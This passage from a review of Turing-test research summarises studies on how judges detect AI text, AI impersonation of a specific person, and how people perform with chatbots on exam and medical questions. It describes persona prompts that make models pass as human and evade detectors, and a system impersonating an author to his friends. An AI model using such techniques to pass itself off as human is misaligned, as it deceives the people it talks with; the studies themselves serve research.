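The judges' explanations are more informative than the final score. After each question, judges said which answer they thought came from a person and why. In 23 cases they mentioned colloquial Finnish, always as a sign that the writer was human. Only 2 of those 23 judgements were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. For instance, when asked what advice they would give their 10-year-old selves, the model replied in casual spoken Finnish and left out a comma, while the person wrote more formally and suggested buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge mistook the model for the person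 because of its style.

In earlier games between people, language had been the most accurate clue, because outsiders often got the local way of speaking wrong. Finnish judges relied on the same clue with a model that could imitate local speech. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that a Turing test depends partly on the judges' AI literacy, or how well they know what AI can and can't do. The judges did better when they looked for signs of a personal life or drew on their knowledge of AI, though the second result fell just short of statistical significance.

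### Groups and friends

In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and models in chat rooms of four for three minutes, then asked each of them to say who was human. The 17 people had an accuracy of 0.72, and the models had an accuracy of 0.47. *Beyond pass or fail* also used models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, as judges.

According to the paper, an answer was correct only if it named every human in the room and no machine, which guessing would achieve one time in eight. The paper's other figures fit better if 0.72 is the share of individual participants that people labelled correctly. In that case the score is less impressive, because someone who labelled everybody "AI" would have scored the same. Half of the participants whom people labelled human were machines, so people mislabelled as many machines as they correctly identified humans. Adding the humans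 they missed, their errors equal the total number of humans, which is also the number of errors made by labelling everybody "AI". People still had some skill, because they labelled 66% of the humans as human but only about 25% of the machines.

The models were small and available for anyone to download, and their messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, so the result is a poor guide to what the leading models could do in a group chat.

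Wellyanto and colleagues asked whether a model could pass as a particular person. Their interrogators chatted with two partners and had to say which one was their friend. In ten groups of three friends, a person played the impersonator, and interrogators chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds.

The researchers then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build a system that impersonated the paper's lead author. The system could search 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations, and its prompt included a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends, who did not know that an AI was involved, mistook the system for him in 7 of 10 rounds when the alternative was a human friend imitating him. When they had to choose between the system and the lead author, they correctly chose him in 13 of 20 rounds.

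None of these rates differs significantly from chance, and all the AI results concern one man, who also had to answer two chats at once. The rules also made recognition harder, because players had to discuss a set problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask the personal questions that friends would normally use. Several friends thought the system overdid his style. One complained of too many emojis, and another noticed that it ignored an insult he would have answered.

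The study restores the human impersonator from Turing's man–woman game as a comparison for the machine. Human impersonators fooled interrogators in 13 of 30 rounds (43%), and the AI did so in 7 of 20 (35%). The groups were different and the numbers were small, so these results do not show whether the AI was worse.

### What does passing show?

Jones and Bergen's results are hard to read as a ranking of intelligence. GPT-4o and ELIZA won about equally often, although GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs and ELIZA mostly rearranges what the user types. The persona prompt also doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without giving the model any new abilities.

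Jones and Bergen still count the result as a pass even though the models needed a prompt, because all programs need instructions of some kind and a model with none would fail simply by admitting to being an AI. But they find it significant that the models could not work out for themselves how to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen describes this as a gap between being able to appear human and knowing what that takes. The Finnish test suggests that newer models may have narrowed the gap. Its researchers had the model write its own role prompt, and it recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional sarcasm.

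Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures humanlikeness. More exactly, it measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or fails to fit their idea of an AI. This explains how a model can beat real people and why ELIZA won some of its games. One interrogator judged ELIZA human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. If people's ideas of AI change, the same model could win more or fewer games.

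Jones and Bergen argue that the persona couldn't have won through tricks of style alone, because the model has to seem more human than the real person in at least half its games. That argument is weaker if interrogators judge mainly by style, and in the Finnish test judges repeatedly chose the model for its casual language, even with a real Finn's answer next to it. Eugene Goostman's persona had excused bad answers, whereas GPT-4.5's persona prompt included instructions to write in a way that interrogators associate with people. Jones and Bergen accept that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang. A study that gave people those instructions would show how much of the 73% came from the role.

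The results are better evidence about models' ability to deceive. To win, a model has to make someone believe something false, and Jones told the university that "models seem to be really good at that". The interrogators knew that one witness was a machine and were trying to find it. Someone chatting with a stranger online usually has no such warning, so a model should be able to pass as human more easily there. But none of these tests measured whether people who mistake a model for a human would then go further, such as by sending it money.

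The remaining objection is about the questions interrogators asked. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, argues that nobody should declare a pass until a model succeeds under stricter conditions. Turing's texts give this view limited support, since he had ordinary interrogators in mind. But he also expected them to ask searching questions, and most interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games made small talk.

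The fifteen-minute games at least partly address the complaint about time, but not the one about skill, because the participants had no training and never learned whether their verdicts were right. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts, rewarding correct verdicts, letting people practise with feedback, and running games that last for hours. If trained interrogators could reliably pick out a model that untrained ones could not, its replies must have contained clues that most people missed.

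## Separating what a text reveals from what judges notice, 2024 to 2026

Interrogators may fail to pick out a machine because its text carries no trace of its source, in which case no judge could do better than guess. They may also miss a trace that is there, which a trained person or a computer program might still find. Either case can produce a win rate of 50%. In October 2026 Qiwei Zhao and colleagues, in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated the two by analysing the texts as well as the judges.

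They distinguish three levels. *Encoding* is how much information a text contains about its source. *Readout* is how well a judge uses that information. *Meta-readout* is how well the judge can report which features of the text guided the choice. A judge can be good at readout and bad at meta-readout, like someone who recognises a friend's handwriting but can't explain how.

### Pairs of answers to the same story

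Zhao and colleagues used the Strange Stories test, in which people read a short story about something such as a lie or a misunderstanding and explain in writing what a character meant or believed. They paired human answers with answers to the same story from OpenAI's GPT-4 (119 pairs) or GPT-5 (120 pairs). They kept only answers that scored full marks, so judges could not identify the AI's answer by looking for a misunderstanding of the story.

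Each of 3,824 people judged one pair. Some had to find the AI's answer and others the human's, and all then explained their choice in writing. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also acted as judges, each judging pairs that included its own answers. In 1996, Stuart Watt proposed tests with a machine as the judge, which researchers call inverted or inverse Turing tests.

To measure encoding, the researchers scored every answer on 12 features, such as length, typos, punctuation, detail and redundancy (needless repetition). They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the odds that the first answer in a pair is the human one:

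log-odds = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₂x₁₂

Each x is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each w is the weight that makes the predictions fit best. To measure readout, they fitted the same equation again to predict which answer the judge chose. Comparing the two sets of weights shows whether judges relied on the features that distinguished the texts.

### The trace was there and people missed it

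The first regression identified the human answer in 98.3% of the pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% of those with GPT-5. The judges did worse, except for GPT-5. The table gives their sensitivity (d′) and the approximate share of correct choices it corresponds to.

| Judge | AI answers from | d′ when finding the AI | d′ when finding the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 (77%) | 1.10 (72%) |
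| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 (65%) | −1.11 (28%) |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 (66%) | 0.27 (55%) |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 (91%) | 2.01 (90%) |

(Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ for each pair from only eight judgements and corrected for perfect scores, so even a pair that every judge got right has a d′ of 2.56. These values are not comparable with those from tests with one hidden partner.)

People who had to pick the human answer from each pair chose GPT-5's almost half the time, which would come close to a pass in a Turing test. Yet the same answers contained enough information to identify their source in about nine pairs out of ten, so GPT-5 succeeded mostly because people failed to use that information.

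The two columns of the table support this. With only two answers, finding the AI's is logically the same task as finding the human's. But people were clearly better at finding the AI's in the same pairs of texts, so the difference must come from how they went about the task.

The 92.5% is a lower bound on the information in the text, because Zhao and colleagues chose their 12 features from cues that judges had mentioned. A program that also used word order, for instance, might find more. The method can therefore show that a trace exists but not that there is none. The figure is a lower bound only if the researchers tested the regression on pairs they had not used to fit it, and the paper leaves this unclear. But GPT-5's accuracy of about 90% as a judge is separate evidence that the trace was there.

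### Length, typos and punctuation

GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, had fewer typos and repeated themselves more. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably longer than people's, and could be told apart mainly by their denser punctuation and lack of typos. People judging GPT-5's answers still gave weight to length. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judges were applying a rule of thumb learnt from older models. Punctuation and the lack of typos may also have been harder to notice than length, which a reader can see at a glance.

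In experiments described in *A moral Turing test*, length and typos also influenced people's guesses about whether a human or a language model had written a justification for a choice. People guessed more accurately than chance, but their accuracy stayed below 75%.

GPT-4 also relied on length, but it tended to pick the longer answer whether the task was to find the AI or the human. This worked for finding the AI and failed for finding the human, which explains the d′ of −1.11.

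Zhao and colleagues measure this kind of mistake with two scores. If eᵢ is a feature's weight in predicting the true source and rᵢ its weight in predicting the judge's choice, then

alignment = Σ eᵢrᵢ / (√Σ eᵢ² × √Σ rᵢ²)

*Overlap* uses the same formula with the minus signs removed from the weights. It measures whether the judge relied on informative features. Alignment also measures whether the judge interpreted those features in the correct direction.

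Suppose only two features matter, length and typos. In the texts, length has a weight of −0.8, because longer answers tend to be the AI's, and typos have a weight of +0.6. A judge who gives length a weight of +0.8 and typos +0.6 has an overlap of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, but an alignment of −0.64 + 0.36 = −0.28. When GPT-4 was looking for the human answer, it had an overlap of 0.84 and an alignment of −0.76.

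People's alignment was 0.78 and 0.70 in the two tasks with GPT-4's answers, but only 0.62 and 0.35 with GPT-5's. GPT-5's own alignment was 0.92 in both tasks.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged answers from their own generation, so the judge and the text changed together. GPT-5 may be a better judge in general, or its own style may have been easy to recognise. Having each model judge the other's answers would help to separate these explanations.

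### GPT-5's stated reasons

To measure meta-readout, Zhao and colleagues compared the judges' written explanations with the weights that predicted their choices. They used GPT-4o to record which features each explanation mentioned and whether the judge took them as signs of a human or an AI. Two researchers checked about 10% of its output.

GPT-5 named many of the features that predicted its choices, but the alignment between its stated reasons and its choices was only 0.30. For example, it described detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI, but its choices leaned the other way. Other things being equal, it was more likely to judge the more detailed answer human. People's explanations matched their choices better, with an alignment of 0.64 and 0.62 in the two tasks that used GPT-4's answers.

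Zhao and colleagues argue that GPT-5 did not simply make up its reasons afterwards, because invented reasons would have matched its choices no better than chance. But invented reasons could have matched better than chance if GPT-5 had merely repeated common beliefs about AI writing, such as that it contains few typos. Some of those beliefs are true, and GPT-5's choices mostly followed the true differences, so its reasons would have tended to match its choices even if it had no access to how it chose.

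The regression could also explain part of the mismatch. Its weight for detail describes the effect of detail when all other features are equal, whereas a judge's explanation describes the answer as a whole. If detailed answers also tended to have dense punctuation, a judge could honestly say that detailed answers seemed AI-like, while the regression could attribute the suspicion to punctuation and give detail the opposite sign.

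Each person judged only one pair, so nobody can calculate weights for an individual. People's explanations matched their choices on average, but this does not show that any one person knew what had guided their choice.

### Recorded conversations

Judging short written answers is very different from a Turing test, because the judges could not ask questions and nobody had told the models to sound human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested machine judges on conversations instead. It used 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Each pair contained one interrogator's conversations with a human and with a machine, and various programs had to pick the one with the human.

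GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right in 89.4% of these games, Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.9% and GPT-5.5 in 75.9%. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6%.

The averages conceal a large effect of the persona prompt that Jones and Bergen gave some of the models.

| Judge | Correct when the machine had no persona | Correct when it had one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
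| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Original interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |

GPTZero was about equally accurate with and without the persona. Hager and colleagues describe it as a detector that relies on how predictable each word is to a language model, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do. The persona changed the character that people and language models saw, but apparently not how predictable the words were. When GPT-4.5 passed by playing the persona, its text probably still contained evidence that a model wrote it. The interrogators missed this evidence, as most people would, because they couldn't measure word probabilities.

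GPTZero's accuracy fell to 59% when the machine was ELIZA, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right every time. ELIZA's replies are obviously mechanical, but they lack the pattern GPTZero detects because ELIZA doesn't write like a language model. DetectGPT, an open-source detector that also uses word probabilities, was only 46.3% accurate overall.

The best judges may also have had an advantage because they came out after the hidden models they judged. Hager and colleagues point out that the judges' training data could have included text from those older models. A fairer test would use judges and hidden models from the same period.

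### Why model judges disagree

A much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, appeared in Nature Human Behaviour the same month as Zhao's. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The tasks included image captioning, word association and conversation. Judges usually saw one answer at a time and decided whether it came from a human or an AI. The researchers concluded that even simple AI judges outperformed people at telling the two apart.

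*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the study's 2025 preprint, explains that most of those AI judges were classifiers the researchers had trained on answers labelled "human" or "machine", rather than chatbots. People correctly identified 67% of the human captions and 46% of the AI ones, while the classifier correctly identified 72% and 83%. But the classifier had learnt from thousands of labelled captions, and people had received no training. In Zhao's terms, such a classifier mainly measures encoding. Its success shows that the captions contain a trace, but is little evidence of whether an AI system reading a caption for the first time would notice it.

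Zhang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by training classifiers on only as many examples as people saw in a separate experiment with feedback. People then did better than the classifiers on captions, worse on word associations and about the same on conversations. ChatGPT, which judged captions without any training, did nearly 10 percentage points worse than people.

Results were very different when language models asked the questions. In *When machines judge humanness*, seven models, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each put up to ten questions to hidden participants. They recognised an AI participant as an AI only three times. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reported this as three in 98 tests, although the study ran 238 in all. The 98 are probably the tests with a hidden AI, because seven questioners, seven hidden models and two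 kinds of prompt would make 98.

The figure of three in 98 may only reflect the models' tendency to answer "human", so their ratings are more informative. On average, they gave AI participants a 0.88 probability of being human and real people only 0.78. The models had therefore detected some difference but interpreted it the wrong way round, as GPT-4 did with length. Their most common reasons were how authentic the participant's personality and emotions seemed. Models can write fluently about both, but a person answering a chatbot's questions may not bother to.

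| Study | What the judge had to go on | Machine judges | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two written answers | GPT-5: about 90% correct | 55% to 66% |
| Hager and colleagues | Two recorded conversations | GPTZero: 89%; GPT-5.5: 76% | 55% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One caption | Trained classifier: about 78% | About 57% |
| *When machines judge humanness* | Answers to its own questions | Seven chatbots: found 3 AIs, probably of 98 | Not tested |

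Several differences between the studies could produce this spread. One is whether judges saw a human and a machine side by side, which makes the task easier. GPTZero was right 77.4% of the time when it classified conversations one by one and 89.4% of the time when it chose between two. The seven chatbots had nobody to compare each participant with.

The chatbots were also older than the best AI judges in the other studies. In Hager's test, GPT-4 scored 48.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 about 60%, well below Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The small models in Di Maio and colleagues' group chats also did worse than people, although their instructions presented the task as a Turing test.

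The hidden models' instructions matter at least as much. GPT-5 was very accurate when judging answers that made no attempt to sound human, but the newer GPT-5.5 was right only 57.6% of the time when the hidden model had been given a persona. Neither result measures how well models recognise AI text in general. A company trying to keep bots off its website would learn more from the second, because anyone running bots can give them a persona.

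Asking questions could help a judge, because a good question can expose a machine. When Zhang and colleagues let people question a human and GPT-3.5 at the same time, the people identified which was which every time, partly because the model's replies sometimes included a statement that it was an AI. Judges reading finished conversations had been right only slightly more often than chance. People made some mistakes with Llama 3 70B, whose safeguards the researchers had disabled, but they got better at detecting it as the conversations got longer.

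Live questioning also makes Zhao's levels harder to separate. If an interrogator never asks the question that would expose a machine, the transcript won't contain the clue. A researcher analyzing the text would then find little encoded information and attribute the interrogator's failure to the machine's skill, even though a better interrogator would have drawn out more evidence.

### Does experience help?

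If people miss cues that a text contains, practice might help them, but the evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues compared people who used chatbots at least a few times a week with those who used them less. Frequent users did better in only one of four comparisons, which was finding GPT-5's answer. There they gave weight to punctuation and typos, while less frequent users still relied on length. They were no better at judging GPT-4's answers or at finding the human answer in pairs with GPT-5. Frequent users may also differ from others in ways besides practice. Jones and Bergen had found no consistent link between chatbot use and accuracy.

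Professional knowledge seems to help somewhat. Zhang and colleagues gave their tests to 33 AI experts, who recognised more of the AI answers than other people did. The experts did not differ significantly from other people in recognising human answers, which suggests that they were more skilled and not just readier to answer "AI". With only 33 experts, though, a small difference could have gone undetected.

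Random assignment would give better evidence about training than comparing experts with everyone else. In Kamali's trial, a short lesson on what to look for raised intelligence analysts' sensitivity to AI-generated images. In Zhang's study, people practised with feedback that told them only whether each answer was right, so they had to work out the clues for themselves. They improved slightly, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The largest gain the researchers describe was in judging eye movements, where accuracy rose from 57.5% to 62%.

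The clues people learn may also go out of date. Someone taught in 2024 to suspect the longer of two answers would have done well against GPT-4, but that rule would have been nearly useless against GPT-5. Trained classifiers have a similar weakness. When Zhang and colleagues tested their classifiers on models missing from the training data, accuracy fell on all three language tasks. The classifiers still did better than people on captions and word associations, but slightly worse on conversations.

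## What people achieve with a model, 2022 to 2026

The judges in those experiments had to work out whether a machine had written a text. Most people who open a chatbot already know it is a machine and want help with a problem, such as a maths question or a worrying pain. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly scored how well people handle such problems with a model's help and compared the result with the model's score when it works alone.

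### From exam questions to conversations

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) proposed HALIE, a framework for testing how people and language models work together. An ordinary benchmark scores the quality of the final output from an outsider's point of view. HALIE also covers the process that led to the output, the user's own experience, and preferences such as enjoyment. In one of its five tasks, 342 people answered multiple-choice questions, half of them with help from one of four language models. The model that did worst on nutrition questions by itself tied for first place when people used it, but there were only six nutrition questions, so this could have been luck.

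In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) repeated the idea on a much larger scale. They collected 7,336 conversations in which people tried to answer 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, with a chatbot. Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the main study, participants earned ten cents for each right answer.

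Chang and colleagues also gave the questions directly to both models, in two formats. One required a single-letter reply, as many leaderboards do. The other let the model answer in its own words, so it could work through the problem first. The table shows three of the five subjects, and its last column covers people who could use the chatbot straight away.

| Subject and model | Model alone, single letter | Model alone, free text | People alone | People with the model |
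|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school maths, GPT-4o | 49% | 85% | 41% | 70% |
| High-school maths, Llama | 30% | 64% | 45% | 62% |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 96% | 97% | 55% | 84% |
| Physics, Llama | 57% | 62% | 46% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 80% | 72% | 73% | 79% |
| Moral scenarios, Llama | 31% | 49% | 79% | 72% |

Across all subjects, the model's single-letter score differed from the accuracy of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points, and its free-text score differed by 10. On high-school maths, people using GPT-4o scored 21 points above the model's single-letter result but 15 points below its free-text result. A researcher could therefore report that people did better or worse than the model alone, depending on which answer format the model was tested with.

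GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank when people used the models. It was 25 points when the models answered by themselves in free text, but 9 among people who used the chatbot right away and 5 among people who first tried each question alone. A company that compared only the models' own scores would overestimate how much its users would gain from the stronger one.

### What happened in the conversations

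A benchmark assumes that the user passes on the question almost word for word, the model answers, and the user accepts the answer. Only 34% of the conversations went like this. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, because people with a problem of their own usually have no text to paste. The figure would probably be higher for students, who can paste questions from a homework sheet.

Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model always got right by itself. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Participants had often asked a related but different question, or left out information needed to solve the problem. In most of these conversations, therefore, the person had no correct advice to reject, whereas the experiments on algorithmic advice mostly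 began with the advice already on the screen.

People sometimes corrected the model too. Some conversations ended in the right answer to questions that GPT-4o got right less than 10% of the time by itself. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 49% of these conversations, which suggests that the user's wording or follow-up questions helped it. In the rest, the user chose the right answer without getting it from the model, though with four options some of them will have guessed.

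### A medical trial with a control group

Bean and colleagues compared people who used a chatbot for medical advice with people who used their normal sources. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed possible conditions for each scenario.

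Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person completed up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions that led to the choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

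People with chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the models alone. They also did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which puts the control group's rate at no more than about 48%.

The models were worse at choosing the level of care, averaging 56.3% correct on their own. People using them were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not a statistically significant difference from the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

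### Where the right answer disappeared

The researchers measured how often a relevant condition was named at each stage. GPT-4o named one in 94.7% of cases when it received the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' final answers included one. The rates for the other models also fell in conversation, from 99.2% to 67.0% for Llama 3 and from 90.8% to 73.2% for Command R+.

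To explain the first drop, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. Only seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

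Two people with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, received opposite advice from GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. The first person received reassuring advice and no question about how the headache began.

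It is therefore hard to say how much of the first drop was due to the users and how much to the models. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors learn to ask. More information from the user or more questions from the model could have prevented many of these failures.

The second drop happened because participants did not pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

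The scoring may exaggerate the gap between participants and the models alone. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being correct. If the models named more conditions than participants did, that accounts for part of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5%. This matters less for the comparison with the control group, because all participants answered the same questions on the same form.

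That comparison has other limits. Participants were paid volunteers who imagined the symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more fully or panic. The chatbot groups also used search engines much less than the control group did, while a patient at home can use both. Few search engines showed AI-written summaries in 2024, but a control group today would probably see them and so would no longer be a group without AI.

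### Can exam questions or simulated users replace people?

Trials with more than a thousand people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper tests to see whether they could predict the results of such trials.

For the first, they took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for doctors. But their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered the matching scenario correctly.

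For the second, they replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and consult one of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their choices were also much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

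Simulated patients scored too high, and their scores did not reliably show which scenarios real people found hard. If they had, simulated patients could still have been useful. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another at choosing the level of care, real people did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. These estimates are imprecise because each rests on ten scenarios.

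Chang and colleagues had more success after training a simulator on real conversations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on what participants had typed and answered for 237 of the ChatBench questions. They then tested it on the other 159. Before this training, the simulator made too few mistakes. Afterwards, its results matched people's more closely:

| Method of predicting people's accuracy on each question | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama |
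|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The fine-tuned simulators look less impressive when compared with the first row. For Llama, the fine-tuned simulator predicted people's accuracy only slightly better than the model's own free-text answers did, and before fine-tuning the simulator was worse than those answers for both models. The fine-tuning data also came from people answering the same kinds of question with the same two models. Microsoft has released the fine-tuned simulators, according to its page for *ChatBench*, but anyone using them with newer models or other tasks would need new data from people to check them.

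### Newer models and the format of the test

The three models in the medical trial date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. Two 2026 studies examined newer models, but they used written cases and simulated patients instead of members of the public.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask for missing information. In July 2026 they sent vague opening messages, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. With four cases and three models, each condition had 12 conversations. In 9 of them, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question, although 8 of the 12 first replies also asked at least three useful questions.

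The researchers then added a short instruction to ask about danger signs first. The models stopped giving self-care advice in their first replies, and each asked at least three useful questions, but they could still miss the decisive one. In one case, a patient who blamed food poisoning for vomiting turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. Only one of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or medicines when given the instruction, and none did without it. The sample is far too small to compare the models, but the results suggest that the first drop in Bean's trial depends partly on instructions that developers can change.

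In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned a different medical study, in which Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. That percentage came from 64 responses to variants of only four cases. The service had to choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now) and was not allowed to ask questions.

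Fraile Navarro and colleagues first changed only the format of the answer to an asthma case they had written themselves, running it 25 times in each format:

| Model | Recommended emergency care, forced letter | Recommended emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
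| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

In their second experiment, they ran six models on the 60 original cases. Accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompt. With a patient-style message, it was 78.7% when the models replied in free text and 84.4% when they had to reply with a single letter. On the four emergency cases, the models appeared to recommend too little urgency in 17% of replies to the original prompt, compared with 50% of free-text replies and 21% of single-letter replies to the patient-style message. These figures suggest that free text does not give a fairer result.

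The 50% partly reflects the scale. All of those free-text replies told the patient to get care the same day, but the scale had no same-day option, so the graders put them under C, care within 24 to 48 hours. Someone who follows the advice will see a doctor sooner than that grade implies, though perhaps not as soon as an emergency requires. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate a change in what the models recommended from a change in how graders classified it. Their results show that the 51.6% is sensitive to the test's design, but they did not test ChatGPT Health itself and so can't give a better figure for it.

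This finding applies to the 56.3% that the models in Bean's trial scored alone for level of care, which also came from multiple-choice answers. In another format, the models' lead over the people using them might have been larger or smaller. The finding does not explain the trial's result, since all four groups chose from the same five options.

### Doctors using models

Doctors seem to gain more from these models than Bean's participants did. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions unaided and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, the doctor switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw only advice made such corrections 30%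 of the time.

Doctors know which details matter, so they may be better at describing a case and judging a reply. We can't tell from the study how much describing cases well helped, because it appears to have given doctors a ready-made answer to each question. If so, they didn't describe the cases to the model and couldn't have left out important details.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials in which doctors using AI showed no clear advantage over the AI alone, so neither trial found complementary performance. In the first (Goh et al., 2025), doctors who used GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In the second (Everett et al., 2026), doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own.

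In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Separating a person's skill from the model's contribution

People may do well with a model because they know the subject, because they are good at working with AI, or because the model is good. Average scores mix all three factors. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated them separately by applying item response theory, a method developed for exams, to data from 667 people in ChatBench.

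The method gives each person a skill and each question a difficulty, and subtracts one from the other. The result is the log-odds of a right answer, a scale on which 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. For person i answering question j alone,

log-odds = θᵢ − βⱼ

where θᵢ is the person's skill when working alone and βⱼ is the difficulty of the question. When the person uses model m,

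log-odds = κᵢ + κₘ − (βⱼ + γⱼ)

Here κᵢ is the person's skill at working with AI, κₘ is the model's contribution, and γⱼ is how much harder or easier the question becomes when people have AI.

In the following invented example, the question has a difficulty of 1 for people working alone and 0.5 for people with AI:

| Person and model | Calculation | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| First person alone | 0 − 1 = −1 | 27% |
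| First person with the stronger model | 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.7 | 67% |
| First person with the weaker model | 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 57% |
| Second person with the weaker model | 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 | 75% |

The second person does better with the weaker model than the first does with the stronger one, because the second is better at working with AI.

A single answer can't separate these quantities, but the method can because about 20 people answered each question, some alone and some with a model. Each person was assigned a model at random, so a consistent difference between the two groups can be attributed to the models. Because each person used only one model, the data can't show whether some people work better with one model than with the other.

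Riedl and Weidmann estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points and that Llama raised it by 16. The intervals around these estimates overlap, so GPT-4o's advantage over Llama is uncertain. People who did worst when working alone gained the most, partly because strong participants had less room to improve.

People who did well alone also tended to do well with AI, but the correlation between the two skills was only 0.34. Solo skill therefore predicted about 12% (0.34 squared) of the differences between people in AI-assisted skill. That figure may be too low, because three questions are a poor measure of anyone's ability. Among participants who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64 and the share about 41%, which still leaves more than half of the differences unexplained by solo skill.

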